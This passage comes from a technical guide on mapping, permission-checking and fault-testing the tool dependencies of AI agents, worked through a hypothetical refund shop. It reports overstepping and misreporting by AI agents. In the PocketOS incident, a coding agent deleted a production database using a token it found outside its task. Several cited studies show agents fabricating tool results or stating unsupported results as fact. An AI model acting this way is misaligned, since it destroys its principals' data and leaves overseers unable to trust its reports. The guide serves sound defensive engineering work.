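| Caller | Decision agent only | Source code, checked against the identity service |
| Permissions | Read the status of any parcel; change nothing | Identity service |
| Data returned | Status, time of the carrier's last update, delivery postcode | Tool description and a real response |
| Depends on | The carrier's data feed, and an access key that expires on 31 March | Owner |
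| Fallback | None; staff can look up a parcel on the carrier's website | Owner |
| Losses it can cause | Refunds for delivered parcels; refusals of valid claims | Severity table |
| Unknown | How often the carrier updates its records | Carrier has not answered |

Source code supplies only part of a row, so a scan can't replace talking to people. The owner should be someone who can get the server fixed or switched off, and that may not be the engineer who connected it to the agent.

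The time of the carrier's last update is easy to omit from the data returned. If the response includes it, the decision agent might notice that "in transit" is a week old. The postcode also belongs in the entry because it is personal information that the agent could reveal to the wrong customer.

Under fallback, "none" is more useful than "retry" because whoever ranks the dependencies can see that the agent has no second source. Teams are often tempted to write "retry", but a retry goes to the same server and will return the same wrong status. A blank could mean that nobody asked, so the last row follows a CISA rule that an author should state explicitly when information is unknown or withheld.

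### Comparing one release with the next

CISA advises producers to issue a new SBOM with every release, and updating the inventory with every release is even more valuable for agents. Suppose an engineer at the shop gives the decision agent access to the refund tool so that it can settle claims under $10 immediately. The package list stays the same because the payment library is already in the code. By comparing the agent inventories from before and after the change, the team would see a new link from the decision agent to the refund tool, with no approval step in between. They would also see that one agent can now both approve a claim and pay it. If the $10 limit exists only in the prompt, nothing outside the model enforces it.

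Dutta and Moharir call this kind of change "agentic authority drift" and suggest checking for it automatically before each deployment. The check should flag a deployment for human review when a link appears or disappears, a permission widens, an approval step or fallback is removed, or the model, a prompt or a tool description changes. If it also stops the release for every minor library update, engineers will soon start approving changes without reading them. Existing tools can do part of this, such as SBOMlyze, which SPDX lists as a tool for reviewing changes between SBOMs in either major format.

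Between releases, the company that runs an MCP server can rewrite a tool's description, and a model provider can update a model without changing its name. The shop should also fetch the tool lists and model versions on a schedule, perhaps every night, and compare them with the inventory. This will detect a new tool but not an unannounced change to a model.

### Signs of bad work

An inventory, however long, can be useless if it doesn't record how its components are linked. A reviewer can test one by choosing the most dangerous tool, which for the shop is the one that issues refunds, and using the inventory to find which agents can call it and whose approval they need. The inventory fails the test if an engineer has to read the code to find out.

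It is another bad sign if entries have no owner, if every entry has the same owner, or if a listed owner is a team that no longer exists. Contacting a few owners is worthwhile because some may not know that an agent uses their system.

The shop should also keep past versions of the inventory. If it keeps only the latest one, nobody can tell whether the decision agent gained access to refunds last week or has always had it. An outdated inventory is worse, because reviewers may rely on it without realizing that it describes a system the shop no longer runs.

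## Finding the dependencies and permissions that appear only at run time

An inventory built from code and settings can miss tools that appear during a session, services behind an MCP server and unannounced changes to a model. It can also fail to show that two of the refund shop's agents share a credential, so revoking it because of a problem with one agent stops both.

The shop can't predict everything an agent will do by studying it in advance, either. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) proved in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break a given set of permissions. Anyone with such a program could use it to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is the halting problem and has no general solution. The theorem doesn't rule out useful checks on a particular agent, and an agent with no route to a tool still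 can't use it. But the theorem is a good reason to watch what agents do as well as read their code.

### Execution traces

A trace records one request as it passes through a system. It consists of spans, each covering a single operation such as a model call. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names for the contents of spans so that software from different companies can read them. Under its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, one refund request would produce spans for each agent's run, model calls and tool calls. Traces therefore include tools that an agent discovered during a session, but only if the agent used them.

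The conventions have separate fields for the model the agent requested and the model that answered. In the project's examples, a request for "gpt-4" gets a response from "gpt-4-0613". When the second name changes, the shop knows it has a new dependency. A trace can't show a change that leaves both names the same, so the shop should also rerun a fixed set of old claims every week and look for changed decisions.

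Traces omit prompts and messages by default, so a standard trace would show that the tracking server responded but not that its response was "in transit". The shop could record the contents, but it would then have to protect another copy of customers' personal data. A trace also ends at the tracking server unless the server's owner continues it.

The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry created a separate repository for them in May, and as of 21 August it had made no official release there, according to TrueFoundry (2026), which sells software for running AI systems. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Conventions for MCP arrived only in 1.39, and version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model provider. If the shop updates the tracing library for one agent but not another, a search for the new field name will miss the second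 agent's model calls. Libraries advertised as supporting the conventions don't always follow them, so somebody should inspect a few raw spans.

### Network, identity and cloud records

Egress records list the connections that leave the shop's machines, including those that no programmer thought to trace. Suppose they show the payment agent's machine contacting a fraud-screening company before every refund. Nobody had put the company in the inventory, but the payment service's code library calls it, and if the company is slow, refunds will be slow too.

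On 30 October, OpenTelemetry released the first stable version of a tool that can collect these records on Linux machines without changes to the agent's code. According to OpenTelemetry, the tool observes network activity through the operating system and recognizes MCP traffic and calls to several model providers. It can't always recover details that exist only inside the application, such as which customer's claim prompted a call. Egress records also show only the first outside machine a connection reaches, so the shop can't find the carrier this way unless it runs the tracking server itself.

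The identity service's logs show which identity obtained a token, when, and with what permissions. They also show which credentials agents share and which nobody has used for months. They don't show what an agent did with its token. Some long-lived keys leave no entries after their creation, because the agent presents them directly to the service it is calling.

Cloud audit logs are written by the service the agent calls, such as a database or payment service. They show which credential performed which operation on which resource, so a deletion appears there even if the agent's own tracing was off. However, cloud services often don't log reads unless the customer turns that on, and audit logs don't record why an agent acted.

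The shop can find shared credentials by comparing the order database's log with the agent's traces. Suppose the database logged 1,000 lookups yesterday under the decision agent's credential, but the traces contain only 940. Either tracing failed for 60 lookups or something else is using the credential. A search by network address might find an old warehouse script that uses it too. Until the shop gives the script its own credential, it can't tell from the audit log which of the two made a change, and it can't revoke one's access without stopping the other.

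### Comparing declared, permitted and used

The shop now has three lists for each agent. The inventory lists the agent's declared dependencies. The identity service and the cloud's access rules show what the agent's own credential permits. Traces and logs show what the agent has used. Calls that a service refused belong in a separate list, because they show what the agent tried to do.

| Declared | Permitted | Used | Likely meaning | Example at the refund shop |
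|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Normal operation | The decision agent reads orders |
| Yes | Yes | No | A rare task, or access left over from an old one | The payment agent's month-end ledger export |
| Yes | No | No | The next call will fail | The intake agent's attachment reader, whose permission has expired |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent has another way in | The payment agent writes to the ledger with an administrator's password |
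| No | Yes | Yes | The inventory is out of date | The decision agent uses a new tool on the tracking server |
| No | Yes | No | Excessive permission | The decision agent can delete orders |
| No | No | Yes | An unknown route, which needs investigating at once | The decision agent reads warehouse data with another agent's credential |

Excessive permission is the easiest problem to ignore because nothing has gone wrong yet. In the logs, it looks almost the same as permission needed only for rare tasks, so somebody should ask the owner before removing access that has gone unused for a few weeks.

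### Testing whether a tool is needed

An agent may call a tool on every request and do just as well without it. To check whether the agent needs a tool, the shop can run the same tasks twice, once with every tool available and once with that tool removed from the agent's list. This removal test should run on a copy of the system that can't move real money. Making the tool return errors or wrong data is a separate test.

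Suppose the shop takes 200 past claims that a parcel never came, and staff have established the right decision for each. The decision agent handles them with all its tools, then without the tracking server, then without a tool that looks up the customer's earlier claims. It calls both tools on nearly every claim.

| Result for each claim | Tracking server withheld | Claim history withheld |
|---|---|---|
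| Right both times | 140 | 169 |
| Right only with the tool | 40 | 11 |
| Right only without the tool | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong both times | 10 | 10 |

With all its tools, the agent gets 180 claims right, or 90%. Without the tracking server it gets 150, or 75%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 8 to 22 percentage points, so the agent clearly needs the server. Without the claim history it gets 179 right, and the interval runs from an improvement of 4 points to a drop of 5. On 200 claims a day, a 5-point drop would mean ten more wrong decisions, which would cost $400. That is enough to count as marginal on the shop's severity scale, so the test hasn't shown that the agent can do without the claim history.

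Smaller drops take many more runs to detect. Language models' outputs vary, so some results will differ between two runs even if the tools are identical. If *q* is the share of claims on which the two runs differ and *d* is the drop in the success rate, an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 7.85 × *q* / *d*² pairs. The next table assumes that 5% of claims come out right only without the tool, as in the example, so *q* is 0.10 + *d*.

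| True drop in success rate | Pairs of runs needed |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 59 |
| 10 percentage points | 157 |
| 5 percentage points | 471 |
| 2 percentage points | 2,355 |

The pairs should come from different claims. Running 20 claims ten times each shows how consistent the agent is on those 20, but reveals little about the other claims it will handle.

Two tools can also provide the same information. If the order database holds a copy of the delivery status, withholding either source alone may make no difference, and the shop would wrongly conclude that it needs neither. It should withhold likely substitutes together. If a tool turns out to be unnecessary, the shop should usually remove it, because the agent can still act on a wrong answer from it.

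### Missing permissions and excessive ones

A missing or expired permission stops work. A permission broader than the task requires lets work continue, but any mistake or theft can then do more harm. The removal test finds permissions whose absence would cause losses. To find excess permissions, the shop has to work out each agent's effective permission, meaning everything the agent could actually do.

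A single credential's effective permission covers only the actions that every limit on it allows. If the payment agent's role allows refunds and ledger entries but its token covers only refunds, the agent can't use that token to write to the ledger. The agent as a whole, however, has the combined permissions of its different credentials. If it can read a file containing an administrator's password, its effective permission includes everything the administrator can do.

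Delegation complicates the calculation. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, has an extension that can record who is acting for whom along a chain of agents. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that recording the chain doesn't limit the authority passed along it. An agent may therefore pass all its authority to a helper that needs very little.

Muruaga proposes a gateway outside the model that checks every tool call and calculates each agent's authority. When one agent delegates to another, the recipient gets only the resources, actions and classes of data that both the delegating agent's scope and the recipient's role allow. The gateway also prohibits some combinations of actions, such as reading confidential files and sending outside email in the same session, even if the agent is allowed to do each separately. These prohibitions accumulate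 with each delegation.

The gateway also keeps a harm budget. Every resource has a rating between 0 and 1, and each agent has a ceiling and a running total of what the chain has spent. With the agents numbered from the start of the chain, and in slightly simplified notation, agent *i* can reach this set of resources:

reach(*i*) = {*r* in scope(*i*) : rating(*r*) ≤ ceiling(*i*) − spent(*i*)}

The theorem is that reach(*i*) is always a subset of reach(*i* − 1), so delegation never increases the resources that an agent can reach. This holds because scopes and ceilings never grow from one step to the next and every agent inherits the amount already used, so neither the list of resources nor the remaining budget can increase. Suppose a coordinating program has a ceiling of 0.8 and has used 0.1, so it can reach resources rated up to 0.7. If it gives the payment agent a ceiling of 0.6, that agent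 can reach resources rated up to 0.5. It can use a refund tool rated 0.4 but not a customer database rated 0.7, even if somebody left the database in its scope.

An agent can't pass on authority it lacks. If the refund shop's intake agent delegates to the decision agent, which delegates to the payment agent, all three therefore need refund authority. The shop should instead let a coordinating program hold all the permissions and give each agent its own share.

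The theorem has limits. Authority may stay the same at every step if nobody configures narrower roles, and the bound fails if an agent can bypass the gateway with another credential. The theorem also applies to only one chain at a time, so ten helpers working in parallel need a shared budget. Most importantly, the gateway doesn't check whether a permitted action is right, so the payment agent can refund the wrong customer without exceeding its scope.

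Muruaga's experiments show the same strengths and weaknesses. One test inserted a harmful tool call into an agent's run after its first legitimate call, so the result did not depend on whether the model would resist an attack. Attempts to send data out succeeded 75–100% of the time without the gateway, depending on the type of attack, and never succeeded with it. In a separate set of 510 attacks that did direct harm, often with a single permitted action, 60.4% still succeeded. The list of prohibited combinations also has to be complete. Leaving out one pair raised the success rate of data theft in that benchmark from zero to 39.9%.

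Across 949 combinations of a task and an attempted attack, the protection lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them outright. Some of those lost tasks are cases of the first kind of permission failure, in which a tighter rule blocks legitimate work. A team that narrows an agent's permissions should rerun the agent's normal tasks afterwards, much as in a removal test.

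### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to customers' Salesforce accounts, where many companies keep sales and support records. Salesloft found that intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025 and then took tokens from Drift's cloud environment (Infosecurity Magazine, *Salesloft*). Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from 8 August to at least 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

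Cloudflare (2025), an internet security company, was one of the victims and published a detailed account. An intruder logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August, explored it for several days, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. The intruder then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. Customers had pasted secrets into their support messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

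All of this could happen without the chat agent malfunctioning. Traces of its conversations would have shown nothing unusual. Cloudflare's egress records wouldn't have either, because the thieves connected directly to Salesforce, and the evidence was in Salesforce's logs. Cloudflare acknowledges that logs of traffic between two outside companies can be hard to capture but considers them essential.

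The tokens also effectively gave access to more than Salesforce records, because some of those records contained other credentials. And Drift had more than one way into its customers' systems. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce account was untouched but one mailbox was exposed through a separate connection called Drift Email. An inventory should therefore list every token that a supplier holds, with its permissions, and not just the supplier.

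Salesloft revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, three days before Salesloft and Salesforce notified Cloudflare. This ended the thieves' access but also cut the legitimate connection, so a company that relied on Drift to pass enquiries to its sales staff had to manage without it.

### The deletion at PocketOS

In the other incident, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds with one call to the company's hosting provider, Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it on X as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

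The agent decided that a deletion would help to fix an unrelated problem, and used a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, says that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete data. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the essentials. The token had access to the whole account, the broadest of four levels. Narrower tokens were available, but Abdelwahab admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious.

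Crane wrote that the backups were gone too. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made them look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate copies for disasters and recovered all the data. Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted data immediately. The API now has the same 48-hour delay.

Scanning the agent's code would not have revealed this dependency, because nobody had given the agent the token. Comparing the token's purpose with its permissions would have revealed it, since managing domains doesn't require the power to delete a database. The shop should therefore search for credentials on every disk an agent can read, and add the access they grant to that agent's effective permissions.

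### Signs that the evidence is too thin

Some teams keep traces only of successful runs, often because the tracing software sends its data when a run ends, so a crashed run sends none. The list of used dependencies then omits those the agent uses only when something goes wrong. A reviewer can check for missing traces by comparing the number of traces with the number of requests received. Any shortfall needs an explanation. So does a quiet period, because an empty dashboard can also mean that reporting has stopped, as OpenTelemetry (2026) warned in November.

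Sampling traces tends to miss rare calls. If the shop keeps 1% of its traces and an agent uses a tool once a day, the shop has about a one-in-four chance of recording that tool in a month. It should keep every trace that contains an error, a refusal or a tool that isn't in the inventory.

Comparing runs can also reveal more serious problems than examining each run separately. In the tests by Boston and colleagues, monitors that looked at one run at a time reported only marginal problems, while 24% of the findings from monitors that compared runs were critical.

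The observation period may be too short or fall at the wrong time. If a tool doesn't appear in 3,000 randomly chosen requests, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 requests use it. Three ordinary days would supply that many requests but miss the ledger export on the last day of the month. A reviewer should ask for the dates of the traces and a calendar of the shop's monthly, quarterly and annual tasks. The shop should rehearse any task that falls outside those dates before removing a permission that looked unused.

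## Making each dependency fail in tests to see what the agent does

The refund shop loses $2,000 a day when the tracking server is running but gives a false answer. To see what its decision agent does in that case, the shop has to make the server fail this way on purpose under controlled conditions, which engineers call fault injection. Withholding the server shows only whether the agent needs it.

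### Between the agent and its tools

The tool call is a good place to inject faults, because everything an agent learns from a tool passes through it. Iannillo and colleagues built a proxy that sits between an agent and its MCP servers to do this. It acts as a server to the agent and as an agent to the server, so neither needs changes.

The proxy handles each call in four stages. It first reads the tool's name and arguments. It then decides whether to inject a fault, using a list of faults and a random number generator with a fixed starting value, so that the same sequence of calls gets the same faults. If it injects one, it can return an error or leave the call hanging without contacting the real server, but to produce a wrong value it forwards the call and alters the server's reply. Finally, it records what it did so that the tester can later check whether a fault fired.

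A tester chooses what fails, for how long and in which tools. The proxy can produce all six failure modes in the earlier table, from a delayed response to a minor mistake. Its delay lasts 30 seconds, half the connection's timeout. For an incorrect output, it replaces about a third of the words in the reply with random values of the same type. Many real failures are much subtler. An out-of-date "in transit" status looks correct, while a parcel record with a third of its words scrambled looks broken, so the shop will have to write some of the test faults itself.

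### How often each failure mode occurs

Iannillo and colleagues used bug reports to decide how often to inject each fault. They collected up to 200 recent issues and proposed code changes, with their discussions, from each of 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers. Removing duplicates, build problems and discussions in other languages left 57,240 threads, which GPT-4o classified by failure mode and persistence. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads as a check. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for failure mode and 0.80 for persistence (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

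Most threads turned out not to describe a failure. Of the 14,829 that did, 261 fitted no particular mode. The table covers the rest.

| Failure mode | Threads | Share | Classified as permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 10,393 | 71.3% | 87% |
| Incorrect output | 1,939 | 13.3% | 89% |
| Silent drop | 1,217 | 8.4% | 79% |
| Invalid output | 584 | 4.0% | 88% |
| Delayed response | 233 | 1.6% | 67% |
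| Minor mistake | 202 | 1.4% | 88% |

Only 104 threads described a transient failure, but bug reports are poor evidence of how often tools have brief problems. People file them when a problem persists after a retry and they can describe how to reproduce it. Hardly anyone reports a timeout that cleared up in five seconds. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and describe their mixture of faults as a stress test, not an estimate of how often tools fail in operation.

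Silent failures are probably under-reported too, because people can't report a wrong value they didn't notice. The reports also come from open-source servers as they were in September 2025, and a paid tracking service will have different problems. The shop can use the table as a reminder of which failures to include, but its own incident records are a better guide to how often they happen, even if it has few of them.

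### The 1,350 runs

The experiment covered every combination of two open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b), three agent frameworks and 25 tasks. Each combination ran three times under each of three conditions: without the proxy, with the proxy passing calls through unchanged, and with the proxy injecting faults in the proportions found in the bug reports. This gave 1,350 runs in total.

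Faults cut the average score for task completion, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The share of runs that finished fell much less, from 95–100% across the different setups to 88–97%. In most cases the agent still gave an answer, but a worse one, so monitoring only for crashed runs would have missed most of the damage. The damage also varied widely by task: scores fell by 19% for unit conversions, because a model can do them without a tool, and by 97% for a task that needed live data about games.

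The larger model had no measurable advantage in handling faults. Iannillo and colleagues measured how much of its fault-free score each model kept under faults, and the difference was close to zero, with a margin of error wide enough to hide a modest effect in either direction. The larger model finished fewer runs under faults, 91.1% against 95.6%, but about half of that gap was already there without faults. Agents built with LangChain, one of the frameworks, coped somewhat better than the others. But they also made fewer tool calls than some and so met fewer faults, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to the framework.

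Each fault applied to all of an agent's tools. Of the 1,905 faults that fired, 99.5% were permanent. A permanent fault, usually chosen at the first call, affected that call and every later one, so in a typical faulted run every tool was broken in the same way from the start. The fall to 3.23 is therefore best read as the effect of losing all tools at once. It is of little use for ranking dependencies, because we can infer little from it about an agent that loses one tool of several or loses it briefly.

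### Loud and quiet failures

By contrast, *ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2025) found that agents coped with most faults. Gupta ran 1,280 tests on 20 simulated tasks, such as booking flights and processing returns. Faults affected roughly one call in six, and an agent could get past many of them by retrying. Agents completed 98.75% of tasks with only timeouts, 97.5% with only truncated responses, and 93.75% with only rate limits, where a service refuses calls that come too quickly. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst differ by four runs. Rewording the tasks lowered success more, from 96.9% to 88.1%. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are old, so the high completion rates are due more to the faults being mild than to the models being strong.

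Truncated data did much more damage in tests by Kaynar and colleagues, who ran four agents 2,100 times with nine kinds of fault in files, databases and web services. When a tool returned partial data as if it were complete, agents stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system denied access to a file, they did so in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure in 78.1%. The difference from *ReliabilityBench* is partly due to the tasks. A shortened list of flights may well still include the one the agent needs, but a total calculated from a shortened list of sales will usually be wrong.

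*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents notice a problem separately from whether they recover from it. Six models worked through 24 tasks, and one fault occurred in the middle of each run. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong.

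It isn't clear whether extra reasoning helps agents handle failures. In Kraishan's tests, reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 percentage points less often than matched models without reasoning, though they changed their plans more often and recovered about equally well. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated 8.3 points more often when they had to work without reasoning aloud. A team that changes its model's reasoning setting should run its fault tests again.

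### Tests on stronger models

The results from two sizes of gpt-oss show that faults do damage and that a sixfold increase in size within one model family doesn't necessarily help. They don't establish how the strongest models of late 2026 would handle the same faults. Both models ran on consumer hardware with a context window of 16,000 tokens, which is small enough for error messages and retries to leave too little room for the task.

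The best results for newer models come from *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), which had agents file an issue and write a report in a private copy of GitLab, a platform for software projects. In one set of experiments, the faults included requests that never reached GitLab and completed changes whose confirmation was lost, sometimes combined with an out-of-date reading. Under each of three recovery policies, Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 84 runs in which recovery was possible. GPT-6.1 Sol matched it except for two runs with unknown outcomes. GPT-4o mini completed between 67 and 82.

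This is real progress, but the prompt made the tasks easier by supplying the exact text of the issue and report and telling the agent to verify the result. A program around the model also handled some retries and blocked duplicate changes. Every run used this program, so the results don't show how much the model itself contributed.

Failures that produce no error message seem harder for agents to handle. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks with simulated tools. Each fault was either explicit, such as an error code, or implicit, such as a negative stock count in a well-formed reply. It affected either the first call to a tool or every call to it. The table below shows the share of tasks that two of the models completed. The second figure in each cell is for runs where the prompt warned that tools might fail and explained how to recover.

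| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 71% |
| Explicit, first call only | 49%; 76% | 60%; 65% |
| Explicit, every call | 27%; 40% | 30%; 43% |
| Implicit, first call only | 6%; 28% | 7%; 43% |
| Implicit, every call | 6%; 25% | 9%; 34% |

An agent could have recovered from an implicit fault on the first call by repeating the call, but without a warning these models almost never did. Even with the warning, the recovery rate across all nine models was 37 percentage points lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones. Both models in the table are older than the two that did so well in *AgentFaultBench*, and the gap may have narrowed since, so it makes sense to test the model the agent will actually use.

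In this study too, larger models were only slightly better at recovery. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary task completion but only 5 in recovery.

The wording of the prompt needs testing too. Zhu and colleagues' warning helped every model, and a prompt by Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest answers after tool failures roughly tenfold. But when Kraishan added a line asking agents to check each result, the agents noticed no more failures than before. Sachin Gupta found that advice can also hurt. When GPT-4o mini tried to finish too early, one version of the program listed the unfinished steps and told the agent to report the task incomplete if a required step remained blocked. Another version only offered one more turn. The advice lowered the success rate by 8.3 points. In all 20 runs that failed only with the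 advice, the agent had met a rate limit lasting one or five seconds and gave up while its tools were still available. GPT-6.1 Sol also did worse with the advice, by 7.9 points, and every loss occurred during a burst of server errors.

### Wrong requests and invented results

A tool can work correctly and still return the wrong information if the request is wrong. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) altered one argument in an agent's first tool call after the model had written it. For example, when London was changed to Manchester, the tool accepted the request and returned accurate weather for the wrong city. Gurram paired each altered run with one in which the same model did the same task without the alteration.

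The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 pairs and seven models. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and had none rejected as invalid, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents seldom noticed that the reply was about another city and then repeated the call correctly.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the scoring method. Gurram used fixed rules to check which calls the agent made, with what arguments, and whether the tools' replies supported the answer. This method showed an increase of 22 points. A panel of three language models, scoring the same pairs against a short description of each task, put the increase at 2.5 points. A program that looked for matching words rated the altered runs slightly better. Word matching can miss an error such as the wrong city, because an answer about Manchester still contains most of the words in "weather analysis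 for London".

Gurram also counted runs in which an agent reported a result from a tool that it had never called. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open-weight model, and these figures are probably underestimates. The program around the model caused much of this fabrication, because it let the model write a tool call and a final answer in one response and accepted the answer without running the call. Of the 469 runs by commercial models that made no tool call, 462 followed this pattern. An agent whose software runs the call before it accepts an answer should fabricate much less. The models in this study are also old.

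Fabrication can make a fragile agent look robust. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no tool call in 165 of its 175 runs with altered arguments, and its error rate barely changed, at about 95% with or without the alteration.

### Whether the agent saw evidence against the false result

An agent that repeats a false result from a tool may have ignored evidence that the result was wrong, or it may never have seen any. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SSCBench* that fault-injection tests usually do not distinguish these two cases, although they need different remedies.

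One of their injected faults made the tool for changing airline bookings report success while leaving the booking unchanged. An agent could discover this by reading the booking again. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report, typically by telling the customer that the flight had changed. In 57 of those 101 runs, the agent never saw the unchanged booking. In 27, it saw the booking only after it had first used the false information, and in 17 it saw it before. Only those 17 runs could show that agents trusted the tool despite evidence to the contrary.

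The models differed sharply in how often they checked the booking. GPT-5.6 Luna reread it before relying on the change in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false report only once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reread it in 30 runs and accepted the false report every time. In a separate comparison of 115 pairs of runs, removing an interface cue to reread the booking raised the number of runs in which the agent accepted the false report from 76 to all 115.

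However, agents can miss an error even when the same tool response contains evidence against it. In another test, the tool gave a false, earlier date for a traveller's return flight but the correct date for the outbound flight, so the traveller appeared to come home before leaving. All 149 runs accepted the false date, including those by GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

The shop should log when the agent sees each piece of information as well as what it decides. If the agent never looks at the information that would reveal the error, the shop can require a second reading. If it looks and carries on anyway, a second reading won't help, and ordinary code should make the comparison. If no tool available to the agent would have revealed the error, the run measures the shop's exposure and isn't evidence that the agent judged badly.

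### A procedure for the shop

The tests need an isolated copy of the system. The shop should copy the order database, freeze a set of parcel records, replace the payment service with a stand-in that records refunds without paying them, and stop all outgoing email. The copy must not contain live credentials, because an agent might find and use them, as happened at PocketOS. Each run should start from the same state and have its own data. Simultaneous runs shared Gurram's simulated calendar, and the results weren't reproducible.

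The shop should next run a set of past claims through the proxy without injecting any faults. Comparing this with a run that bypasses the proxy shows whether the proxy itself changes the results. Iannillo and colleagues found no clear effect from their proxy. The shop should then repeat the fault-free run, because agents are inconsistent even when nothing is wrong. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Timeouts and wrong values lowered that figure by too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

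The shop then injects one fault into one tool and reruns the same claims, so that each run with the fault can be compared with one without it. It should score both runs by what happened, checking the stand-in payment service for a refund. It also needs to count the claims passed to staff, because an agent that passes on every claim makes no wrong payments but also saves no work.

Once the shop has tried each fault alone on every call, it can vary how long the fault lasts. Random schedules work badly for short tasks. The intermittent faults in the 1,350-run study fired only six times, because the typical run made two tool calls. Specifying which calls fail, such as the first, or the first and third, works better.

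The shop should test combinations of faults last. There are too many to test them all, since ten single faults already make 45 pairs. It should begin with pairs that could have a common cause, such as two services in the same data centre, and pairs in which one fault disables the check that would catch the other. Failures in the middle of a payment and errors that spread from one agent to the next need separate tests.

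### The procedure applied to a stale shipment status

The shop selects 100 past claims in which a customer said a parcel never came but it had arrived. The right decision is to refuse the refund or pass the claim to staff. For the main fault, the proxy replaces "delivered" with the parcel's previous status, "in transit", and keeps the time of that earlier update. The agent can then see that the status is, say, nine days old. That is reason enough to ask a person to check the carrier's website, though it doesn't prove the parcel arrived.

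In one variant, the proxy also removes the update time. In another, only the first call returns the old status, and a second call would return the current one. For comparison, the shop also tests a plain error message. All the results below are invented.

| Fault in the tracking server | Claims in which it fired | Wrong refunds | Extra cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 | – |
| None, repeated | – | 5 | – |
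| Error message, every call | 92 | 6 | $40 |
| Old status with its update time, every call | 92 | 36 | $640 |
| Old status with its update time, first call only | 92 | 33 | $580 |
| Old status without an update time, every call | 92 | 73 | $1,380 |

To calculate the daily cost of each failure, the shop subtracts the 4 wrong refunds in the first null run from the number in the failure test, then scales the difference to the 50 such claims it receives each day. The old status with its update time led to 32 extra wrong refunds per 100 claims, which is 16 a day, or $640.

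The error message produced only two more wrong refunds than the null run, and the two null runs differed by one, so there is no sign that it leads to wrong payments. It does leave claims for staff to handle. The old status loses money even if it lasts for a single call, because the agent rarely checks twice. Showing the update time is a simple change to the server that roughly halves the loss. Without the update time, the agent had no way to tell that the status was old, so a better model would probably do little to reduce the 73 wrong refunds.

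In eight claims the agent decided without consulting the server, so it never encountered the fault. A measure of how the agent reacts to an old status should exclude those claims, which gives 32 extra wrong refunds in 92 claims, or about 35%. The estimate of daily cost should include them, because the agent will skip the server in real operation too.

The shop would then run the same claims with the claim-history tool switched off as well. If wrong refunds rise further, the agent had been using a customer's earlier claims as a partial check on the tracking server.

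### Signs of bad work

The most common weakness in test plans is that they include only clean error messages, which are the easiest faults to inject and the ones agents handle best. In the example above, testing only these errors would have produced an estimate of $40 a day for the cost of a faulty tracking server. A reviewer should ask to see at least one test in which a tool returned a false value in the correct format, and should judge whether that value would have fooled a person.

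Results may also include runs in which no fault fired, as in 12% of the runs that Iannillo and colleagues set up to have a fault. Excluding those runs increases the drop in score from 60% to 67%. A fault can also fire without changing anything. Kaynar and colleagues found that their truncation fault had no effect in 84 of the 307 runs in which it fired, for instance because the reply contained only one row. The proxy should therefore log the reply before and after the change.

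It is suspicious if an agent does equally well with and without a fault. The agent may be robust, or it may have stopped calling the tool, and the number of calls in each run will show which. A report with only one fault-free run per task is also suspect, because readers can't tell how much the results would have varied without a fault.

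## Ranking dependencies by the consequences of their failure

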